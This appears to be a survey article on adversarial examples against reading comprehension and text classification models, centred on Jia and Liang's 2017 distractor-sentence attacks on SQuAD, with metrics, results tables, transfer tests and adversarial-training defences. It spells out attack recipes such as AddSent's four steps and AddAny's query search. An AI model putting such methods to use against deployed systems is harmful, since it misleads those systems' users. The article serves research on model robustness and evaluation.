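# Adversarial examples against reading comprehension systems and text classifiers

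## What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly, although a human would still answer correctly. In text, it might be a news item that a classifier files under the wrong topic after one letter is changed, or an encyclopedia paragraph that leads a system to answer a question with the wrong name after a sentence is added at the end. Some researchers build such inputs to find out whether a model with good test scores has learned to read or only picked up shortcuts. Others care more about what a spammer or fraudster could get past the model.

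An adversarial example must be designed to make the model fail. Typing mistakes also cause errors, but nobody chose them with the model in mind, so they count as benign noise. The definition must also refer to a human reader, though not every published definition does. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) requires only that an attacker "intentionally designed" the input to cause mistakes. Taken literally, that would include a question so garbled that nobody could answer it.

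Most attacks change an existing input. The change, called the perturbation, can be a flipped letter, a replaced word or an added sentence. An attacker can also write an input from scratch. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, counts these inputs as adversarial examples too, although there is no original to compare them with.

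In the strict sense, which Xu and colleagues define and which is the useful one, a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong output. For example, a fraudster who attacks a credit-scoring model benefits only if it outputs the label "creditworthy". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, so the distinction disappears when a model has only two labels. People also use "targeted" loosely for any input meant to make a system fail, and Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, use "targeted model" for the model under attack.

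### From spam filters to image classifiers

Spammers were attacking text classifiers well before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. Early filters worked until senders learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification*. They modelled the contest as a game in which every edit carries a penalty for the spammer, since a message that no longer sells the product is useless to him, and they assumed that he knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their simulated spammer could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. When the search got started, the median number of word changes needed was 10 to 34, depending on the filter and the word list, but finding them took a median of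 9,000 to 261,000 trial messages. The term "adversarial examples" comes from later research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found changes to photographs, too small to see, that made a classifier return a label of the researchers' choosing. In one set of pictures, it labelled every altered image an ostrich. They called the altered images adversarial examples and noticed that many of them also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data, an effect now known as transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a one-step method. The speed made adversarial training practical, in which a model trains on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. On handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate under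 their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Two tasks: finding an answer and choosing a label

Much of the work on text uses one of two tasks. The first is reading comprehension, usually on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. The system has to choose from all possible spans, without a list of options.

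One paragraph, about the American football final Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won an earlier final at the age of 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Suppose a system answers "Elway". A strict measure called exact match gives it nothing, which seems harsh. The usual measure, F1, gives partial credit by comparing the words of the prediction with the words of the reference answer. Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, here 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, here 1 out of 2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

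$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.67$$

If the reference answer is "John Elway", the slightly longer answer "by John Elway" has precision 2/3 and recall 1, so it scores 0.8. A name that shares no words with the reference scores 0. The scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If several people have supplied reference answers to a question, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, which papers usually multiply by 100.

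Because F1 gives partial credit, a system can score 75 without getting three questions in four right. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 86.8 for people on the test set, mostly because people disagreed over inessential words at the edges of an answer. Their own baseline model scored 51.0. By 2020 the best systems scored more than 40 points above that baseline, as Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Scores were already rising fast when Jia and Liang wrote. They reported 84.7 for the best system and 91.2 for humans, and doubted that the small gap meant the systems understood what they read.

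The second task is text classification, where a model assigns a label from a fixed list. A classifier for the AG News collection labels each article World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology, and a sentiment classifier labels each review positive or negative. Scoring is simpler here because each label is either right or wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right.

### Loss, gradients and what the attacker can see

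A classifier normally produces a probability for each label, and the loss turns these into one number that measures how badly the model did. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the loss small, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the loss large.

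The gradient shows which way to adjust it. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number goes up. The algorithm that computes slopes for the parameters during training, backpropagation, can compute them for the input as well. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method, needs nothing more:

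$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters and $J$ the loss. In this untargeted attack, the perturbation $\eta$ changes every pixel value by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the slope of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. A targeted attack uses the loss for the desired label and moves the pixels against the slope to reduce that loss.

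Text has to be converted to numbers before it can have a gradient. The simplest way is to represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 in that character's place and zeros everywhere else. With 26 letters, the vector for "c" has a 1 in third place and 25 zeros. The gradient then contains a slope for every letter that could stand at that position, including the 25 that are not there now. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses these slopes to choose which single characters to change.

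A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer had white-box access, and Lowd and Meek's had only black-box access. White-box attacks better show how badly a model can fail, but black-box attacks are often more realistic because many owners keep their models' parameters private.

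Black-box attacks also differ in what output they need from the model. Some of Jia and Liang's attacks use only the final answer, while others need the model's probabilities for all possible answers. Probabilities make the search much easier because they shift a little with each change to the text, even when the answer stays the same. Most attacks also have a budget, which limits the number of edits to the text or queries to the model.

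### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Digital images commonly store each pixel value on a scale of 256 levels, so differences smaller than 1/255 of the range are lost. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.007, about the smallest step the image format can record. Nobody can see such a change, but its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and an average magnitude of 0.01, the shift is 7, which can easily be enough to change the label.

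The shifts add up only because the attacker chooses the direction of each one. Random changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. Designed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

None of this applies directly to text. There is no letter 0.7% of the way from "a" to "e", so whatever the gradient is, the attacker has to make a whole substitution, which a reader can see. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "this was a good movie". If "good" is changed to "bad", a sentiment classifier should change its label, so counting the new label as a successful attack would treat a correct answer as an error.

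Attacks on text need some substitute for invisibility. TextAttack sorts the usual ones into two families. In the first, the new text must look like the old, perhaps with a few characters changed, and a good spellchecker may undo the damage. In the second, the new text must mean the same as the old. This is closer in spirit to the image case, but machine paraphrasing was unreliable when Jia and Liang were writing, and they point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

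Their own solution was to change the meaning on purpose. One of their examples has a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question of which city he moved to in 1880. The answer is Prague. Now compare two sentences that an attacker might add:

- "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880."
- "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

To a human these are about different people and different years. A model that mostly matches words against the question may treat them as the same and answer "Chicago" after reading about Tadakatsu. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, where a model treats two texts as the same although their meanings differ. The image attacks exploit oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer although the meaning of the input has not changed. A text classifier that changes its label when one letter is flipped is also oversensitive. AddSent,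 Jia and Liang's main attack, exploits overstability by adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph.

An attacker who wants to expose oversensitivity must preserve the text's meaning, while a sentence added to expose overstability must differ enough in meaning from anything that would answer the question. If the attacker had added the sentence about Tesla himself, the paragraph would contain two candidate answers, and "Chicago" would no longer be clearly wrong.

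### Accuracy under attack, and when it is a fair measure

Jia and Liang put the evaluation into two formulas. A test set $D$ consists of triples: a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. Write $v$ for the F1 score that a model $f$ earns on one triple. Standard accuracy is the average score:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a),\, f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes a triple, and possibly the model too, and returns an altered triple $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the average score on what the adversary returns:

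$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

An adversary that uses the model to choose its changes produces a different altered test set for each model, with the changes that reduce that model's performance most. If the adversary doesn't use the model, all models can be evaluated on the same altered test set.

The formula allows any adversary, including a useless one that attaches wrong answers to ordinary questions and drives every good model's score towards zero. Jia and Liang therefore require the altered triple to be valid, meaning that a human would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$, and close to the original. Without closeness, an adversary could substitute an unrelated and much harder question, and a low score would not show how the model handles small changes. Researchers can check validity by asking people, but closeness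 is vaguer (Jia and Liang put the word in quotation marks), and in practice the definition varies by attack, such as one added sentence or a cap on the share of altered characters.

For classifiers, papers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews and an attack that alters characters. The sentiment classifier got 157 reviews right before the attack, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack overturned 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly classified, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. The attack changed about 15.5% of the words on average, or roughly three in a review of nineteen. The success rate leaves out the 43 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while the accuracy under attack includes them, so one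 paper's success rate can't be compared directly with another's accuracy under attack. Neither figure depends on whether a human would still give the altered review its original label, which someone has to check separately with readers.

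## Jia and Liang 2017: distracting sentences added to a paragraph

AddSent, the main attack in Jia and Liang's paper, generates a distractor sentence for each question and adds it to the end of the paragraph. The question and the reference answer stay the same, so the distractor must closely resemble the question without answering it.

Jia and Liang added the distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They avoided the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and the middle because an extra sentence there could separate a pronoun from what it refers to.

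### The four steps of AddSent

Their worked example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

Step 1 changes the question so that the finished sentence will be about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms in WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". For names and numbers it uses GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 100 numbers and places words from similar contexts close together. The program picks the nearest word with the same part of speech, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". The question now reads "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the paragraph as it was.

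Step 2 provides a false answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types, mostly kinds of name and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each. The fake answer for any person is "Jeff Dean". The software recognised the true answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, not as the name of a person, place or organisation, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

Step 3 combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules for different grammatical patterns. The ABC question consists of "what", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The rule for this pattern puts "of" and the fake answer between the noun phrase and the verb phrase, which produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

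That sentence is odd but grammatical, while the rules often produce ungrammatical ones. For the question about Tesla's move to Prague, they produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." In step 4, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, independently correct the sentence, producing up to five versions. Three other workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. AddSent adds each remaining version to the paragraph in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If no version remains, the model gets the original paragraph.

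### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent requires only the model's final answers to a handful of queries. AddOneSent picks one of the approved versions at random without querying the model, so every model is tested on the same altered paragraphs, and an attacker could prepare them without knowing which model they will be used against.

AddAny needs much more access, and it drops grammar altogether. It starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common English ones and improves them one position at a time. The candidates for a position are 20 random common words plus every word of the question. AddAny tries each candidate in that position, queries the model, and keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 score most:

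$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a}) \, F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer and $P(\hat{a})$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $\hat{a}$ after reading the altered paragraph. Suppose the correct answer is "Prague", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest over answers that share no words with it. The expected F1 is 0.9. If a new word lowers this probability to 0.8, the model still answers "Prague", but the expected F1 falls to 0.8, so the search can keep the word and try to lower the score further.

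One pass covers all ten positions, and the search makes up to six passes, stopping as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of zero. If it has not stopped after three passes, it adds four new random sequences and searches all five in parallel. For a question with ten different words, there are 30 candidates for each position and 300 queries per sequence in each pass, so an example that needs all six passes can take about 5,400 queries. On the Tesla paragraph, Jia and Liang's search produced "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the model answered "medical".

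AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the candidate list. This tests whether the added words must come from the question to mislead a model. For the Tesla paragraph, the search found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", which changed the model's answer from "Prague" to "york hotel".

All four are black-box attacks, since none of them uses gradients.

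### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two neural network designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. Each had a single-model version and an ensemble version, which combines the predictions of several models. All the experiments used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from SQuAD's development set, because the test set is not public. Without an attack, the four models averaged about 76 F1.

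| Attack | Text added | What the attacker needs from the model | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Final answers to up to five queries | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, often over thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Probabilities, often over thousands of queries | 6.7 |

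They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent, so the attacks did not depend on a quirk of BiDAF, the model they were tuned on. They did not try AddAny on the twelve because some of these models did not expose their probabilities.

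A model's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score under attack. The BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2, while Dynamic Chunk Reader, which started almost eleven points lower, fell only to 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under attack, at just over 46. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer relating distant parts of the paragraph to one another helped Mnemonic Reader gather the evidence for the right answer, but they did not test this.

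The averages probably understate the drop in scores, because AddSent leaves some paragraphs unaltered. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, which describes the released data, lists 3,560 question-paragraph pairs for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. If both files include the 1,000 originals, as the numbering of the examples suggests, then only 787 questions received a distractor sentence. If the models scored their usual 75.4 on the other 213, their average on the paragraphs that AddSent changed would be about 26.

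The approved versions for a question all come from the same raw sentence, so they mostly differ in wording. For example, "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago" give the same information. Choosing the worst wording for each model, as AddSent does, lowered the four models' scores by another twelve points compared with AddOneSent. So besides being overstable, some of the models were oversensitive, meaning that they changed their answers when the same irrelevant fact was reworded.

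AddCommon provides similar evidence. In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question is which act sets the terms for judging someone insane, and the paragraph names several acts of Parliament. The attack added "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", and the model switched from the correct act to the British Nationality Act 1981, which was already in the paragraph. The added words contained no plausible wrong answer, so overstability can't explain the error, and it is hard to say what does.

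How much harm common words do seems to depend on the task. *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) adapts AddAny to questions about plots, which the model answers by choosing from a list. Common words alone had little effect on the models, and words from the question did more harm. This makes sense if part of AddCommon's success on SQuAD comes from the answer format. A SQuAD model can return any span, including a piece of the gibberish such as "york hotel", but a model that chooses from a list can't.

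### Whether people fall for the same sentences

Jia and Liang also tested people, because an attack that misled people as often as machines would prove little about machines. Three crowdworkers read each original and altered paragraph and copied their answers from the text. Jia and Liang used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

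Human accuracy falls by 13.1 points on AddSent, a third of the fall for the models. Much of this fall comes from the way AddSent picks its sentence. The attack tries up to five versions and counts only the worst result. A model gives the same answer every time it reads the same text, so an extra failure must come from the extra version. People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the distractor. Suppose a group of three readers gets 5% of questions wrong for such reasons. The chance that five separate groups all answer correctly is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The worst-case rule would then record an error on about 23% of the questions, even if the added sentences had no effect.

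AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because people see only one version and have one chance to slip. On this test, people lost 3.4 F1 points, while the sixteen models lost almost 29. The human errors on AddSent fit this explanation. When people got a question right at first but wrong under attack, their wrong answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. Applying that share to the 13.1-point human loss on AddSent gives about 3.6 points, close to the loss on AddOneSent, though the comparison is rough because it applies a share of errors to a fall in F1.

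Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures on AddSent. In one case the added sentence contradicted the right answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had minor grammar mistakes, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." None of the mistakes made a sentence hard to understand, so nearly all these examples were valid.

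The evidence that people would still answer correctly is weaker for AddAny. The search needs far too many queries to run against people. Jia and Liang could have shown people the gibberish it found against a model, but they instead read 100 failures themselves and found none in which the added words contradicted the answer. It would be surprising if many readers answered "medical" to a question about a city, but there is no human score to compare with the models' 6.7.

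### Why the models chose the wrong sentence

Jia and Liang examined questions that a model had answered exactly right before the AddSent attack but answered wrong after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the new answer was a span in the added sentence, so the models were usually picking the false answer that the attack supplied.

BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so it could place the end in the added sentence and the start in an earlier one, producing a very long answer. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set. Match-LSTM works in a similar way but has a fixed rule against very long answers.

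In 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, the distractor had a different name in 75 cases, an antonym in 33 and a different number or date in 17, with some sentences combining several of these changes. The crowdworkers had made other alterations in seven cases, and not all of them were helpful. For example, for a question about how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

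These results show that the models missed changes a reader would notice, but they don't explain why the models preferred the added sentence to the one that held the answer. An example from Jia and Liang's conference talk suggests a reason. The question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" According to the paragraph, quite a few Huguenots arrived "as late as 1700; thereafter, the numbers declined", so a reader has to connect "thereafter" with 1700. The distractor is "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675." It is about the wrong colonists, but its wording is much closer to the question because AddSent made it from the question. The BiDAF ensemble answered "1675".

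The BiDAF ensemble did better under AddSent when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording, as would be expected if the model relies on matching words. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. It also did better on short questions, with those of eight words or fewer making up 32.7% of the successes and only 11.8% of the failures. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the overlap between a short question and the distractor but leaves many other words to match in a long one.

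Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found with a later model, in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, that a count of shared words is still too crude to predict whether an attack will work. Their attribution method divides the credit for an answer among the words of the question. It starts from an empty question, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how strongly each word pushes the probability of the answer along the way. For a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia, the word "Australia" got a lot of credit. AddSent had replaced it with "New Zealand" in the added sentence, and the attack failed. When the researchers put "Australia" back but kept Adelaide in place of Victoria, the model changed its answer.

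For another question, the model gave little weight to "Super" in "Super Bowl", so adding a sentence about the "Champ Bowl" was enough to make it answer incorrectly.

Mudrakarta and colleagues checked the pattern on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack. AddSent sentences changed 508 of the answers. The attack failed in 63% of cases where the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had been important to the model, and in 40% of the rest. A word's importance therefore helps to predict which attacks work, though far from perfectly. AddSent alters words without knowing which ones the model relies on, so it sometimes removes the word that would have led the model to choose the wrong answer. An attacker with access to gradients could keep that word and change the others. But keeping more words brings the sentence closer to really answering the question,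 so someone has to check more carefully that the example is still valid.

### Which attacks transfer to other models

AddOneSent works on any model by design. For AddSent and AddAny, Jia and Liang tested each of the four development models on the examples built against the other three. Each row of the table gives one model's F1 scores, and each column shows which model the attack used to build the examples.

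| Model reading the examples | Built against Match-LSTM single | Built against Match-LSTM ensemble | Built against BiDAF single | Built against BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AddSent** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM single | 27.3 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 33.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| BiDAF single | 40.3 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 39.1 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
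| **AddAny** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM single | 7.6 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 54.1 | 11.7 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| BiDAF single | 57.1 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 25.0 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 60.9 | 54.8 | 46.4 | 2.7 |

AddSent examples are only slightly less effective against models other than the one they were built against. The average score is 31.3 on the original model and 36.1 on the others. The 36.1 is still lower than the 43.4 under AddOneSent, which picks a sentence at random, so a sentence that misleads one model is more likely than a random one to mislead another. Some of this transfer is expected, because AddSent chooses from at most five versions and will often pick the same one for two models.

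AddAny examples transfer much less well. The average score is 6.7 on the original model and 51.0 on the others. They transfer best from the BiDAF ensemble to the single BiDAF model, which scores 25.0, and examples generally transfer a little better between versions of the same design. The average of 51.0 is some 25 points below the models' ordinary score, so the gibberish also distracts models it wasn't built for. But AddAny does more damage to the original model mostly because it queries that model thousands of times, so an attacker who can't query the target model would do better with the grammatical sentences.

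### Training on the distractors

Jia and Liang tried the obvious defence, adversarial training, on the single BiDAF model. The full attack was too expensive to run on all of the roughly 87,500 training questions, so they left out the crowdworkers. They ran only steps 1 to 3 and used the raw sentences without correcting their mistakes. They trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and a control copy on the originals alone.

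| Test data | F1 after training on originals only | F1 after training on originals and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while the score on ordinary paragraphs fell by less than a point. Jia and Liang then built AddSentMod, a variant of AddSent that puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses a different set of fake answers. If the answer is a person, for instance, AddSentMod uses "Charles Babbage" where AddSent uses "Jeff Dean".

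These changes make no real difference to a reader. They also made almost none to the control copy, which scored 34.8 on AddSent and 34.3 on AddSentMod. But the retrained copy fell from 70.4 on AddSent to 39.2 on AddSentMod. It therefore beat the control copy by more than 35 points on the attack it had trained on, but by less than five on a closely related one.

Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. In every altered training paragraph, the distractor came last and its false answer came from a list of 26. A model that learns these two regularities can get the training examples right without comparing Tadakatsu with Tesla. Because AddSentMod changes the position and the answers together, it is unclear from the scores which regularity mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*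 (2018) tried to keep models from relying on these regularities by varying both the distractor's position and its false answers during training.

The result also makes AddSent awkward as a benchmark. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) points out that developers who know how the test makes its distractors can train on similar ones and score well without solving the wider problem. Those who know nothing about the distractors can do little except raise ordinary accuracy and hope it helps, because the range of possible sentences is enormous.

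### Did the models understand what they read?

Jia and Liang wanted a test that would reward "real language understanding", a term they never define. Even without a definition, their experiments establish the narrower point that sixteen models with good scores could not reliably tell a sentence that answers a question from one that mostly repeats the question's words. The standard test had not revealed this.

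AddOneSent is the best evidence for that claim, even though it lowered scores the least. It adds sentences without searching for a particular model's weak points, and these sentences hardly affected people, yet all sixteen models lost at least 20 points.

AddAny's score of 6.7 is the most striking figure in the paper, but it is less informative about understanding. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses test sets built from a model's mistakes. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on such a set, so the score can't measure its ability. AddAny differs somewhat because it starts from a random sample of questions and has to find a failure for each, but it keeps searching until the model fails or the passes run out. A score near zero mainly shows that the search is effective and that, for almost every paragraph, some added sentence makes the model fail.

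In his thesis, Jia traces part of the problem to SQuAD itself, where every question has an answer in its paragraph. A model trained on such data never has to decide whether a sentence really supports an answer. It only has to find the span that seems most closely related to the question, and many paragraphs contain few plausible candidates. If the question asks for a year and the paragraph contains only one, the model can ignore nearly everything else. On this view, the models had learned an easier task than reading. The attack then tested whether they could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that is merely related to it, which their training had seldom required. Their failure doesn't prove that the same designs couldn't have learned this distinction from better data.

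Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tried to supply such data in *Know What You Don't Know*, which introduced SQuAD 2.0. They added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, written by crowdworkers to look like answerable ones, so a model also had to recognise when to give no answer. A strong system that scored 86 F1 on the old version of SQuAD scored only 66 on the new one. The idea is close to AddSent, whose first step turns an answerable question into one that the paragraph usually can't answer.

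By 2020 the best models also did very well on SQuAD 2.0, and Jia was not entirely happy about it because he thought he and his colleagues had stayed too close to the idea of distractors and had not collected varied enough questions. Questions of this kind soon stopped being difficult once models could train on them. This was much the same result as in the retraining experiment, but on a larger scale and with questions written by people.

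All sixteen models predate modern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before it trains on the task. Bowman complains that later papers often cite the 2017 result without mentioning this, and leave the impression that it applies to the models of their own time. One of his examples is an award-winning 2020 paper that used the result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then, models from 2018 and 2019 had roughly halved the error rate on AddSent.

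## Distracting sentences after 2017: retrained readers and large language models

Later reading comprehension models were fairly robust to AddSent's distractor sentences, some because of better training data and others because they used larger pretrained models. Other kinds of distractors misled large language models, though the newest of these seem much less vulnerable, at least when nobody has searched for the text that misleads them most.

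### What varied training repaired

Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF model did badly on AddSentMod, which changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal tested the two changes separately. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF, with pretrained word representations, on data that included 20% altered examples.

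Their own generator, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all the answers of the right type in SQuAD's training data. A false city, for example, can be any city among those answers. The table gives F1 scores for three copies of the reader.

| Training data | Ordinary paragraphs | AddSent (distractor last) | Distractor first | Distractor at random | AddSentMod (first, new fake answers) |
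|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor from the end to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained copy's score by 27.6 points. Changing the fake answers as well lowered it by only another 5.1, so the copy had mostly learned to skip the last sentence. When the distractor could appear anywhere, 77% of this copy's errors were still spans from the distractor.

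The model trained on varied distractors scored about 77 wherever the distractor appeared and whatever the fake answer was, but it lost 2.6 points on AddSent itself. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that loss by marking each word in the question or paragraph that had a synonym or antonym in the other. The marks hardly helped a model trained only on ordinary data, which seldom required it to recognize antonyms.

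About 64% of the final model's remaining errors were on questions it had got wrong without any distractor. In another third, the model chose an answer from the distractor, mostly where AddSent had swapped a name or where the distractor was malformed and actually answered the question, which makes the example invalid. The repair is good, but every test in the table uses AddSent's way of rewriting a question, so the scores don't show how the model would handle misleading sentences built differently.

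### Pretrained readers, and a score that is hard to trust

Larger pretrained models further narrowed the gap between ordinary and adversarial scores. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on common training sets. Among the models with at least 85 F1 on ordinary data, the best score on AddSent was 84.1, 9.7 points below the same model's ordinary score. The best on AddOneSent was 85.0, a gap of 8.8 points. In 2017 the most robust published model, Mnemonic Reader, had lost 33 points on AddSent. Some of the weakness remained, since people had lost only 3.4 points on AddOneSent.

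Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report almost closing the gap between a model's scores on ordinary and AddSent examples. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, on a mix of both, which raised exact match on AddSent from 68.90 to 88.43. Adding a training objective that rewards the model for ranking the right name above other names of the same type in the paragraph raised it to 89.89, less than a point below the model's score of 90.73 on ordinary examples.

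The model was trained and tested on output from the same generator, so its score of 89.89 corresponds to the 79.55 in the table above. That earlier score fell to 46.85 on AddSentMod. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test on AddSentMod and leave AddOneSent to future work.

They also do not explain how they divided the data. One of their error tables covers 3,560 items, the size of the released AddSent file, and they trained on 1,779. Nearly all their AddSent scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, so they probably split the file in half. Unless they kept all the wordings of a question's distractor in the same half, the model was trained on many of the test questions, with the same answers and nearly the same false sentences.

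The training data also included some of the questions used to measure ordinary accuracy, because Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh measured it on SQuAD's development set, the source of AddSent's questions. This overlap may partly explain why ordinary accuracy rose from 85.46 to 89.97 after training on distractors, when Wang and Bansal's fell slightly. It can't be the only reason, because a smaller ELECTRA lost 15 points on ordinary questions after similar training.

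In a side experiment, they added four other kinds of distractor to the training data, saw the AddSent score fall from 88.43 to 86.12, and concluded that variety was of little value. Wang and Bansal saw an almost equal drop, but also a gain of 30 points on AddSentMod. Only a test with a changed attack could have shown whether ELECTRA made a similar gain.

### False paragraphs that almost answer the question

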